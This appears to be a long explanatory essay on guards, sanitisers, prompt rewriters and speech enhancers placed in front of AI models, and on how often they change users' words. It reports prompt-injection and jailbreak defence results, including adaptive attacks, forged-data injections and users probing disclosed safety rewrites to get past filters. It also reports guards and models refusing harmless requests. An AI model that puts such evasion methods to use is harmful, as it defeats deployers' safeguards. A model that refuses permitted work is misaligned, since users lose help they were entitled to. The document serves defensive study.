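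| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Average attack success rate | Prompt read aloud | Up to 20 voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.5% | 17.6% | 45.8% |
| Guard | 30.7% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 44.1% |
| Defensive prompt | 46.1% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% |

The guard stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts read aloud but was almost useless against an attacker who kept changing the voice. The defensive prompt protected better but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Commercial systems may behave differently. All the speech was synthetic, so real callers may also behave differently.

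Guards for text can do much better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), every model with at least three billion parameters let through all 150 harmless prompts, including those that resembled attacks. With only 150 prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, three of the five larger classifiers caught between 96% and 99% of prompt injections, and the other two caught about 80%.

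The remaining false alarms fall mostly on particular people, such as security analysts, who can expect more refusals than the average user. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested injection detectors on harmless writing about security. Every type of detector wrongly flagged well over 10% of the examples from outside sources, at any threshold that kept overall detection good. The best detector assigned high confidence to its mistakes, possibly because it had learned to react to security vocabulary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar pattern in one guard, Granite, whose false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on harmless prompts with one suspicious word to 10.6% on those with three. Two other guards raised no false alarms on these prompts, but the test contained no attacks, so a guard that never flagged anything would also have scored perfectly.

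### Sanitisers that only delete

Long documents are harder for guards to screen, because the attack may be one sentence among thousands. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three detectors on texts of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Two flagged every text, clean or not. The third flagged no clean texts but missed 50% to 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the kind of document.

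PISanitizer deletes suspicious tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place. It gives the document to a small language model and tells the model to follow any instructions it contains. The model generates one token, and the program reads the attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token in the document influenced that output. An injected instruction tends to show up as a run of high weights. The program smooths the weights, joins nearby peaks and deletes the strongest group if it passes a threshold. It repeats this up to five times to catch multiple injections. Attackers face a dilemma because an instruction that a model is more likely to obey is also easier to find.

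Without a defence, the attacks on a small Llama model succeeded 27% to 100% of the time. With PISanitizer, none succeeded more than 4% of the time, and neither did six adaptive attacks that Geng and colleagues designed. The sanitiser removed less than one token, on average, from a clean text. When there was an attack, about one in five of the tokens it deleted were legitimate, which may be why code-completion scores didn't fully recover.

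DataFilter, another defence, uses a generative model to produce a filtered copy of the text. On a task that asks which of 30 paragraphs matches a summary, DataFilter cut accuracy from 100% to 33% even when there was no attack, while PISanitizer kept it at 100%. This was a hard test for DataFilter, because its developers had built it for shorter texts. A sanitiser that only deletes text can also do damage if it deletes the wrong words. PromptLocate, which works this way, scored even lower than DataFilter, at 27%, because it wrongly judged clean documents to be attacked and cut large parts of them.

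A sanitiser that deletes words can delete the wrong ones. It can reverse a sentence by dropping a "not", or in effect substitute one word for another. If it cuts two words from "The dose is fifty, not fifteen", the result may be "The dose is fifteen". The deployer can, however, compare the two versions and list every missing word. PISanitizer, which looks for instructions to delete, is also unsuitable for the user's own message, because a request consists of instructions. It can protect only the material that the user or the agent brings in.

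Other designs reduce these risks. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a sanitiser that removes whole sentences and keeps the others in order, so it can't drop a "not" from a sentence it keeps, although it could delete an exception stated in its own sentence. The sanitiser in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) always looks for injections but deletes them only if the deployer switches deletion on. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and replaces most of what it removes with a placeholder, so the main model's input shows that something is missing. One of its rules removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed, which would block a common fraud but presumably also genuine notices from suppliers.

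Rules can damage legitimate text when it is unclear what they should remove. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that forge data instead of giving orders, such as an email whose body imitates a second email from a trusted sender. They tested a sanitiser that strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. It stopped nearly all the attacks on JSON data, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because links and file paths need those characters too. On web pages, accuracy fell from at least 97.8% to 67–81%.

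Choi and colleagues got a better result by leaving the content alone and adding a random code that an attacker can't guess to the name of each data field. In the JSON test, this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, and four of the six models lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy. The method worked less well in a full agent, where it cut the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%.

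### Changing the main model

A deployer with access to the main model's internals can leave the input alone and correct the model's internal processing instead. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) did this for speech models, against attacks that added faint noise to spoken requests so that the model would comply with them. It compared the model's activations (the values its artificial neurons take) for clean and attacked recordings, and identified the neurons that the noise disturbed most. It then replaced those neurons' values with the ones from the clean recording, a technique known as *activation patching*.

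Djanibekov and colleagues compared patching with a standalone denoiser, which cleans the recording before the model hears it. The denoiser raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%, but it also raised the word error rate on clean speech from 2.64% to 3.40% and lowered the model's conversation score from 6.77 to 6.28 out of ten. They blame excessive smoothing, which removes sounds the model needs. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language part of the model did less damage. It kept the conversation score at 6.80 but still raised the word error rate to 3.15%.

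The method still partly depends on cleanup, because in real use there is no clean recording to copy values from and a denoiser has to approximate one. The researchers used a denoiser when they measured quality but real clean recordings when they measured security, and no single test covers both. They also prepared the attacks against the undefended model. Patching triples the computation and can't be used by a deployer who rents the main model.

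Training is the more common way to change a model, and Google's results with Gemini show that it can help, but it can also do serious harm. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small models that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. On harmless tasks, the original models failed to produce a valid first action about 3% of the time. Two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, raised that failure rate to between 46% and 77%, all before the agent had read any outside material. Some agents recovered. A Llama model with StruQ training still finished 80.4% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% for the original, but a Mistral model with SecAlign finished 1%, down from 50.5%. Meta's later version of SecAlign lowered performance by only one point, so training doesn't have to do this much damage.

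Larger recent models seem to need less protection against prompt injection. Choi and colleagues ran 935 standard prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% succeeded, which they attribute to the model's training. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often, but a paraphraser could hardly lower the 0.2% rate and might still damage the input.

### Keeping untrusted data apart

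Isolation uses the user's unaltered request as the standard for judging everything else. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model plan the task before the agent reads any outside material. The plan lists the actions the agent is expected to need and the details each must contain. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, an injected instruction to book a flight from London to New York doesn't fit the plan.

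A fixed plan is too rigid, because an agent often learns what to do next from what it reads. A second component therefore checks departures from the plan. It lets the agent read extra material freely but allows an unplanned change or outgoing message only if it matches the user's intent. Failing that, the system asks the user. A third component removes instructions that conflict with the request from the material the agent has retrieved. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

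| System | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| With checks on departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| With conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The full system provided most of the security but lowered task completion by about six points. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the tests counted every question to the user as a refusal. Putting a paraphraser in front of this system would weaken it. If the paraphraser dropped "but don't copy legal" from a request, the plan would have no basis for forbidding copies to legal.

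Agents complete fewer tasks under stricter isolation. CaMeL assigns all decisions to a model that never reads untrusted material, and it tracks where each piece of data came from. In Choi and colleagues' tests, its strictest setting stopped every forged-data attack, but the agent completed 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks that Li and colleagues tried it on.

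### Refusals and silent rewrites

A nurse can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question, complaining to the deployer or looking the answer up elsewhere, but a fluent answer to a slightly different question gives the nurse no reason to do any of these. Deployers can also count refusals, which they can't easily do with silent rewrites.

That advantage has to be weighed against how often refusals and silent changes happen. VoiceShield added 136 refusals per thousand harmless requests. Suppose a rewriting layer silently changed the meaning of ten per thousand. Ignoring how many attacks each system stops, the guard would be the better choice only if one silent change did more harm than about 14 refusals, which is surely true for drug doses but probably not for dinner recipes. The choice is much easier with a text guard that has a 1% false-alarm rate, because it would wrongly refuse only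 as many requests as the rewriting layer changed, and users can see a refusal.

Users can contest a refusal only if they find out about it. Li and Zhao describe agent software that treats a refusal as a temporary error and keeps retrying, with the same result, until it runs out of steps. The user is left with an unfinished task and perhaps no explanation. Even in a chat window, a fixed refusal is hard to challenge unless the product shows that a guard blocked the request and offers a way to appeal.

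### When the input has to be converted

Supporters of cleanup layers can reply that leaving the user's words alone is often impossible. A main model that takes only text needs phone calls transcribed and scanned pages converted to text, and no model can take in unlimited text.

For speech, this reply is much weaker than it used to be. According to OpenAI's reference for its Realtime models, they take audio directly, and a separate recogniser produces the transcript. The transcript may differ from what the model understood, and developers should treat it as "a rough guide". In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports telling a voice agent, "My wifi doesn't work." The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model used the audio rather than relying on the transcript, and responded correctly about the wifi.

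The separate transcript can still lead a text guard to approve or block words the main model never received, and someone investigating a complaint may find the wrong sentence in the log. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that using different models for the transcript and the reply can produce discrepancies, and shows developers how to get a transcript from the Realtime model itself.

A model that takes in audio may not make good use of it. Billa compared speech models with pipelines that transcribed the audio first and used the same underlying language model. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. On another task, both misheard "mountie" as "Amante" and missed the clue that the question was about Canada. Ultravox was apparently still converting speech to text internally.

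Background noise hurt the direct route more than the pipeline. With a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a statement was positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the accuracy of a pipeline using the Whisper recogniser fell by only 2.6 points. Billa's formula counts all the evidence in the audio, including any the main model can't use, and a good recogniser may extract more of that evidence than the main model can. These speech models are now well behind the best available, so the gap may have closed.

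Models that read images and many languages also make other conversions optional, but agents on long jobs still need compaction, whatever kinds of input the model accepts. The deployer can store the full history and let the agent search it, but if the summary omits one of the user's side constraints, the agent has no reason to search for it.

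## The case for rewriting only when the user can see it

When a product has to rewrite a message, it could show the user the new version and let them correct it. The pharmacy's voice assistant could ask, "You're now on fifteen milligrams, is that right?" and the patient could answer, "No, fifty." People who hold this middle view accept a rewrite if the user knows about it, can restore the original wording and can fix a mistake before it does harm. Products that already rewrite image prompts, spoken requests and news headlines vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

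### Prompt rewriting in image generators

OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023 and had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests before passing them to it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed prompts to get more compelling pictures. It also enforced OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms and giving specific attributes to people the user had not described. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriter to describe a wider range of people.

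OpenAI acknowledged that these rewrites "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. But Microsoft, which also offered the model, described the rewriting as improving diversity and quality "while maintaining intent".

Developers could at least read the rewritten prompt, which the programming interface returned as a "revised prompt" along with the picture. They couldn't switch the rewriting off, according to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, but they could ask for their words to be left alone. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, suggested opening the prompt with an instruction to use it "AS-IS". Such requests didn't always work. In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer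 asked for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees and said that the prompt needed no more detail. The revised prompt added a sky-blue backdrop and leaves like knights guarding a castle.

People using ChatGPT had less reason to suspect that their prompts were being rewritten. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the rewriting "a stealth moderation system", because ChatGPT could reword a prompt instead of refusing it when the prompt seemed to break the rules by accident.

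In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much rewriting prompts hurt users' results. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts, with a bonus for the closest matches. One group used the older DALL-E 2, another used DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, and a third used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction that suppressed most of the rewriting. None of the participants knew that a model might change their prompts. With rewriting mostly suppressed, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on a scale of image similarity. With normal rewriting, the lead was only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues also read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

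The task was hard for a rewriter because every participant wanted an exact copy of something. A person who types "a cosy cabin" with no particular cabin in mind may well prefer the embellished version. But the experiment also suggests that hiding the rewrite makes it harder for people to learn how to prompt the model. About half of the full gain from DALL-E 3 came from people adapting their prompts to it. They wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did and were more likely to refine an earlier attempt. Adapting is harder when people can't tell whether a stray tree in the picture came from their own words or the rewriter's. Jahani and colleagues didn't test a version in which people could read the rewrite, so it is unclear how much of the loss that would recover.

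### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature within about three weeks. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

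Raghavan's post doesn't explain how the tuning worked. Google may have trained the behaviour into a model or added words to users' prompts, so the episode is not a confirmed case of a cleanup layer changing a request. But the error resembles the one OpenAI had described four months earlier. A default meant for prompts that leave a person's appearance open, such as "a portrait of a veterinarian", was also changing prompts that mostly determine it, such as "a German soldier in 1943".

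If a rewriter was responsible, showing users its output would have let them delete the words it added. The pictures were so absurd that users could see something was wrong without a notice. A notice would matter more for a mistake that only a historian would spot.

### What image systems disclose now

OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 on May 12, 2026, according to *Images*, one of its reference pages for developers, but the company still rewrites image prompts. When a developer uses the current image tool, the main model automatically revises the prompt, and the developer can read the revision. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which is the more likely reading but not the only one, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Developers can also call the image models directly, but the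 current models then return no revised prompt. This could mean that the prompt isn't rewritten or that the developer can't see the rewrite.

Google's Imagen models had a rewriter switched on by default as of March 2026. Developers can turn it off, but Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that picture quality may suffer. The developer interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Longer prompts are in greater need of checking because they have more conditions that a rewrite could drop. Google Cloud's web console is better designed because it shows users the enhanced prompt in a window, where they can edit it before generating anything.

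Venice, another image service, rewrites a prompt only if the developer asks, and returns the new text. Venice recommends leaving the feature off for long, carefully written prompts. Rewriting can delay the result by up to about 30 seconds.

Of these interfaces, only Google's console shows the rewrite to the person who typed the prompt. The others give it to a developer, who may not pass it on. Someone using a greeting-card app would then see only the finished picture.

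### Voice assistants that learn from rephrasing

Amazon decided against asking users about each rewrite. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer in the Alexa voice assistant that corrects users' requests. For example, a user asks for the band Imagine Dragons, the speech recogniser writes "play maj and dragons", and Alexa can't find the artist. Some users give up, but others repeat the request more clearly, and the layer learns from them how to correct the request for other people.

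It starts with three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers. Requests that follow each other within 45 seconds form a session, and each session ends in success or failure. For an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the layer estimates

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\,\sum_{n} P_n(t \mid s)$$

where $P_n(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a user who starts with *s* is asking for *t* after *n* steps. The result is the probability that someone who starts with *s* ends up succeeding with *t*. If the best replacement scores higher than the chance of immediate success with *s*, Alexa makes the swap for future users.

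In a live test, the rewrites cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, 11.8 rewrites were improving results for every one that made them worse, so about one in thirteen was harmful. This counts each rewrite once, however often Alexa used it, and leaves out those with no statistically clear effect. One bad rewrite changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have been failing for a while, so users asked for something similar instead, and the layer treated their second choice as a correction.

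The ratio may overstate how well the system works, because Amazon judged success largely by the absence of complaints, and a listener who lets the wrong song play looks satisfied. Still, when annotators reviewed 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites before launch, they found almost the same ratio, 12.0. Complaints therefore seem to be a fair guide to errors in music requests, though they would be a poor guide to errors that users can't hear.

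Ponnusamy and colleagues decided against asking users to confirm every rewrite because it would be "an added friction". They are probably right about songs, because a user can hear the wrong song within seconds and say "stop". That lets the user reject a bad rewrite, as a confirmation would, without delaying everyone else.

Hidden rewrites caused a different problem for the system that learned from them. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a misheard "play theme", which the rewriting layer changes to "play team by lorde". Users stop complaining, so "play theme" starts to look like a request that works. The layer then drops the rewrite, and the complaints return. Treating every rewrite as equivalent to the user's request causes the opposite error. If the layer changes "play la da dee"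 to "play lady", the system counts complaints about "lady" against "play la da dee", which had been working.

The solution was to track which words came from the user and which from the rewriting layer, and to judge whether each rewrite had helped. This cut failures by 23% to 31% across six languages compared with the older version. A popular rewrite that suddenly went wrong could still affect many customers for a long time, because new complaints would have to outweigh its record of success. Amazon relied on separate, more frequently updated checks to limit the damage.

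### Labels on Apple's news summaries

Apple's notification summaries are for people, not a main model, but they are a useful test of labelling. The iPhone feature condensed news alerts into summaries that seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists three false summaries that carried the BBC's logo. One said that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Another said that Luke Littler had won a world darts final that had not yet been played, and the third said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

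Apple suspended news summaries in January 2025 and put more warnings on its other summaries. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes a test version of the iPhone software that set summaries in italics, warned of possible mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen. News summaries returned later that year in a test version of iOS 26, but only for users who chose them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported that the option came with a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report a bad summary. The summaries were still sometimes wrong, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* covered a new batch of strange ones.

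The red warning discloses the risk, but it applies equally to every summary, so it doesn't help a reader pick out the false one. To verify a summary, the reader has to open the article, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. And although the reader has agreed to the risk, the BBC hasn't agreed to have its name on a headline it didn't write.

### What each design costs

A notice with a link back to the original takes almost none of the user's time, but it works only if people read it, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Jahani and colleagues hid the rewriting from everyone, and Amazon's tests compared rewriting with no rewriting, so neither measured the effect of a notice. A better experiment would plant errors in some rewrites and count how many users caught them with and without a notice. Until someone runs it, the best choice is probably a notice that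 shows the changed words, such as "Dose: 15 mg", rather than a general warning such as "AI may have altered your message", because a patient who sees the dose can check it.

Requiring users to confirm each rewrite forces them to respond, but it takes time. Suppose each confirmation takes five seconds and the rewriting layer changes the meaning of one message in a hundred. Users then spend more than eight minutes on confirmations for each error they catch, even if they read every rewrite carefully. After ninety-nine correct rewrites, many people will probably approve the hundredth without looking. Eight minutes is well worth spending to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a wrong song. A deployer can reduce the time by asking for confirmation only of numbers and names, or only before an action that can't be undone.

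Passing both the original and the rewrite to the main model requires no effort from the user, though the longer input takes more computation. In the pharmacy case, the main model would regain the evidence for "fifty" that the transcript left out. Base44, a service for building apps, already returns an original advertising prompt alongside its enhanced version, but it sends them to the program that requested them, not to a model. Amazon's 2022 results offer some indirect support, since its learning system improved once it could tell the two versions apart. It is not yet known how well a main model would handle a conflict between them. The design also can't be combined with a paraphrase defence, because the attack string would still reach the main model, and it doesn't help with compaction, where the full history no longer fits in the model's context window.

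Logging rewrites for later review doesn't interrupt the user, but it can't prevent harm the first time an error occurs. Amazon compared failure rates with and without each rewrite and withdrew the rewrites that did significantly worse. This method finds common errors but would miss a single error in one patient's dose. If the log kept the recording, the pharmacy could at least establish afterwards what the patient had said. Owners of the faulty Xerox scans often couldn't establish what their original documents had said. However, keeping the original input reduces privacy, because the deployer also keeps the names and card numbers that its safety layer was supposed to remove.

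### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A user who can read a safety rewrite can also use it to find a way around the safeguard. If an image generator returns a prompt with a celebrity's name removed, the user can try nicknames and physical descriptions until the generator leaves one in. This gives deployers a reason to hide safety rewrites, even if they are willing to disclose rewrites that only add detail.

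Hiding rewrites from users protects less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues got adaptive attacks past a paraphraser without access to its output, though reading the paraphrases would presumably have made the search faster. OpenAI published the kinds of changes that DALL·E 3's rewriter made and gave developers every revised prompt. It also blocked some prompts outright and checked the finished pictures, so it didn't depend on the rewriter alone.

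In a prompt injection, the attacker and the user are usually different people. If a layer rewrites a stranger's email before an assistant reads it, the assistant can show the user what changed without telling the stranger anything. Showing the change is harder with jailbreaks, since the user is the attacker. The deployer could show the rewritten request but withhold the rule that triggered the change. If that reveals too much, the deployer can refuse the request openly, which gives the attacker little information.

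## How often speech cleanup and transcription change the words

The choice between these designs would hardly matter if cleanup layers almost never changed a message. Speech is a good test because researchers can run a recording whose words they know through a layer and count the differences. On the pharmacy call, both the enhancer and the recogniser could change the patient's words before any text rewrite. Cleaning a recording can halve the errors in its transcript or multiply them several times, depending on the enhancer and the noise.

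### How an enhancer produces a wrong word

A generative enhancer usually works in three steps. An encoder converts the noisy recording into numerical features, a second model predicts what those features would be if the speech were clean, and a vocoder or similar decoder generates a new waveform from the prediction. Most wrong words come from the second step.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT-SE*, describe an enhancer that predicts clean speech as a sequence of tokens, 50 for each second, picked from a list of 4,096. If *h* stands for the features of the noisy recording and $c_t$ for the token at step *t*, the model gives a sequence of *T* tokens the probability

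$$p(c \mid h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, h)$$

The model chooses each token based on the recording and the tokens it has already chosen. When noise or echo has ruined the recording, the model gets little information from it and mostly continues its own output with whatever usually comes next. If a passing lorry drowns out the second half of "fifty", the model still has to choose tokens for the rest of the word, and the decoder will render them as clearly as any others.

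Rong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StuPASE*, measured how much a speech enhancer's word accuracy depends on the features that describe speech sounds. Their enhancer cleans these features, then generates speech from them. On recordings with strong echo, its output had a word error rate of 7.89%, measured against a recogniser's transcript of the clean original. Using uncleaned features raised the rate to 19.79%, and withholding the features raised it to 36.36%. An automatic naturalness score fell only from 4.01 to 3.75 and then to 3.25, still far above the untreated recordings' 1.30.

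Converting speech into tokens can lose words even when there is no noise to remove. Yan and colleagues converted clean recordings to their token format and back, and the word error rate rose from 2.43% to 5.64%. Restoring the detail the tokens discard lowered the rate to 2.72%, which is why their enhancer has an extra stage to predict that detail.

An enhancer can also change the voice while keeping the words. *PASE* calls a change of words a linguistic hallucination and a change of speaker an acoustic one. In its experiments, a version that rebuilt speech only from features describing speech sounds had a word error rate of 7.62% and a similarity to the original speaker of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding features that carry pitch and timbre raised the similarity to 0.80 but left the word error rate almost unchanged, at 7.50%. A transcript would not reveal this difference, though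 it might well matter to a bank that recognises customers by voice.

*Are These Even Words?* (2025) describes a more extreme failure that a listener would at least notice, in which a generative model given badly degraded input produces speech-like sounds that aren't words.

### Anchoring the output to speech sounds

PASE reduces linguistic hallucination by starting from WavLM, a Microsoft model that learned to fill in hidden stretches of speech from the sounds around them. The researchers trained one copy of WavLM to output the same features from noisy recordings that another copy produced from the clean versions. When they trained the same network without WavLM's earlier training, the word error rate was 38.62%, compared with 7.62% with it.

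PASE still relies on a prior, though a better one. WavLM learned from audio alone, but it also picked up longer patterns that resemble words and grammar. An enhancer built on it may do worse with a rare drug name than with a common word, and an average error rate would not show this difference.

Rong and colleagues built StuPASE by retraining PASE to produce speech with no added echo (the original kept some) and replacing its last stage with a more powerful generator that gradually turns random noise into speech. The table gives word error rates from the two papers, which each used 1,000 recordings with simulated noise. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the papers used different recordings and recognisers.

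| Audio | Test in *PASE* | Test in *StuPASE* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.60% | 3.14% |
| Noisy, untreated | 14.35% | 14.74% |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.93% | 13.46% |
| FlowSE | 30.13% | 27.84% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 21.32% | 25.97% |
| PASE | 7.49% | 13.95% |
| StuPASE | not tested | 11.57% |

PASE nearly halved the errors in its own test but barely reduced them in the second, which included heavier echo. Adobe's commercial enhancer made the transcripts worse in both tests, although its output scored highest for naturalness in the first. FlowSE, an earlier generative system, roughly doubled the errors. These results support choosing the anchored designs over earlier generative ones, but how much they improve on unprocessed audio depends heavily on the recordings.

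LIFT-SE, from October 2026, had the lowest word error rate on echoing speech in a comparison that included PASE and StuPASE. Yan and colleagues also tested several enhancers on a harder set of recordings in several languages. All of them greatly improved automatic scores for sound quality, but TF-GridNet and a successor to PASE left the word error rate close to that of the untreated audio. UniSE, another generative system, had the best score on one of the quality measures but a very high word error rate.

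### Speech that listeners prefer

That harder set came from a public competition, which Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*. Research teams submitted 32 systems to repair speech damaged by up to five kinds of distortion at once, such as noise, echo and lost data packets. The final test had 900 recordings in six languages. Japanese was one of them, and the official training data contained none. The main results for two of the systems were:

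| Audio | Listener rating out of 5 (English only) | Character accuracy, English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.13 | 70.3% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Winner, not generative | 3.24 | 79.2% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| T13, purely generative | 3.69 | 68.0% | 20.1% | 36.8% |

Listeners rated T13 highest in its track, and it came first on all three automatic scores that measure sound quality without comparing it to the original. But a speech recogniser transcribed its output less accurately than the untreated audio. Saijo and colleagues listened to samples and found that T13 sometimes invented speech in heavy noise. Some of its Japanese output sounded like English or other European languages, which dominated its training data.

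Listeners could not penalise changed words, because they heard each sample without the original and rated its "overall quality". Saijo and colleagues therefore suggest that natural-sounding speech could score well even if its words were wrong. The ratings covered only English, where T13 did far less damage than in Chinese or Japanese, so they don't show that people liked the garbled Japanese. Even in English, though, listeners preferred T13 to the winner, whose output was 11 percentage points more accurate.

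Character accuracy depends on a speech recogniser, which might transcribe synthetic speech poorly. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) avoided this problem in *Too Good to Be True* by asking 20 people to type what they heard. Word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) was 85.6% for noisy recordings and 69.0% to 81.2% after enhancement, depending on which of five enhancers was used. The purely generative enhancer that scored highest on an automatic measure of sound quality had the lowest word accuracy. All five were trained on one older dataset, so the best current systems may do better.

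De Oliveira and colleagues also warn against testing an enhancer with only a strong recogniser, which can fill in a garbled word from the rest of the sentence. StuPASE's error rates come from OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a strong recogniser, so they may understate the damage a listener would hear. They could also overstate it, because a recogniser can fail on speech that people understand.

### When enhancement makes recognition worse

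Deployers who clean audio for a speech recogniser care more about the transcript than about how the audio sounds. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a popular enhancer improved transcripts. The researchers work at EkaCare, an Indian company that makes software for writing up medical consultations, and employees recorded 500 mock consultations in English. The researchers then made nine noisy versions of each recording by adding hospital background sounds, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or electronic hiss, each at three levels. Four recognisers transcribed the original and noisy recordings with and without enhancement.

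Speech enhancement made the transcripts worse in all 40 comparisons, as measured by semantic word error rate, which treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same. The median increase was 3.3 percentage points. The worst cases were in the loudest steady electronic hiss, which is not a usual hospital sound. There, the rate rose from 11.2% to 57.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 16.2% to 51.1% for Whisper. In the loudest hospital background noise, it rose from 7.3% to 12.3% for Gemini and from 8.8% to 25.8% for Whisper. Enhancement raised the rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points even on the original recordings, with no noise added.

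As a rough estimate, if each word had an independent chance of error at Gemini's rates for hospital noise, about 60% of twelve-word requests would contain at least one mistake without enhancement and 79% with it. Real errors cluster in the worst recordings, so the true shares are probably lower, and many of the mistakes would be harmless. Neither this study nor the others on enhancement counted how many errors changed the meaning.

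The enhancer in this study, MetricGAN+, is a mask filter and cannot generate a new word. But it can remove part of a word, and a recogniser may then use its language prior to fill the gap, where a person might ask what was said. A filter is therefore less safe when a generative layer processes its output than when it is used alone.

Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found similar harm from SAM-Audio, a generative model from Meta that isolates one kind of sound from a mixture. They used its smallest version, with the prompt "speech", to process 929 clips from Bengali travel videos and 824 clips of noisy English, then transcribed the output with five sizes of Whisper. Transcription was less accurate than with the original audio in every comparison. On the Bengali clips, Whisper large-v3's word error rate rose from 65.8% to 77.4%. On the English clips,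 the base model's rose from 10.5% to 21.7%, even though a standard measure of signal quality improved for 72% of them.

Only four of the ten comparisons are informative, because in the other six the word error rate was already above 100% before any enhancement. On the untreated English clips, large-v3 had an error rate of 119% while the much smaller base model had 10.5%, which suggests a fault in the set-up. In all four usable comparisons, the error rate rose after enhancement, by 9 to 12 percentage points.

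Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations. Recognisers such as Whisper learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, much of it noisy, so they may already cope with noise and even use faint cues that an enhancer removes. Enhancers also add artefacts, such as smeared or abruptly changing sounds, that rarely occur in the recordings a recogniser learned from. The better a recogniser copes with noise, the less it gains from noise removal, but the artefacts still hurt it, so enhancement is more likely to do more harm than good.

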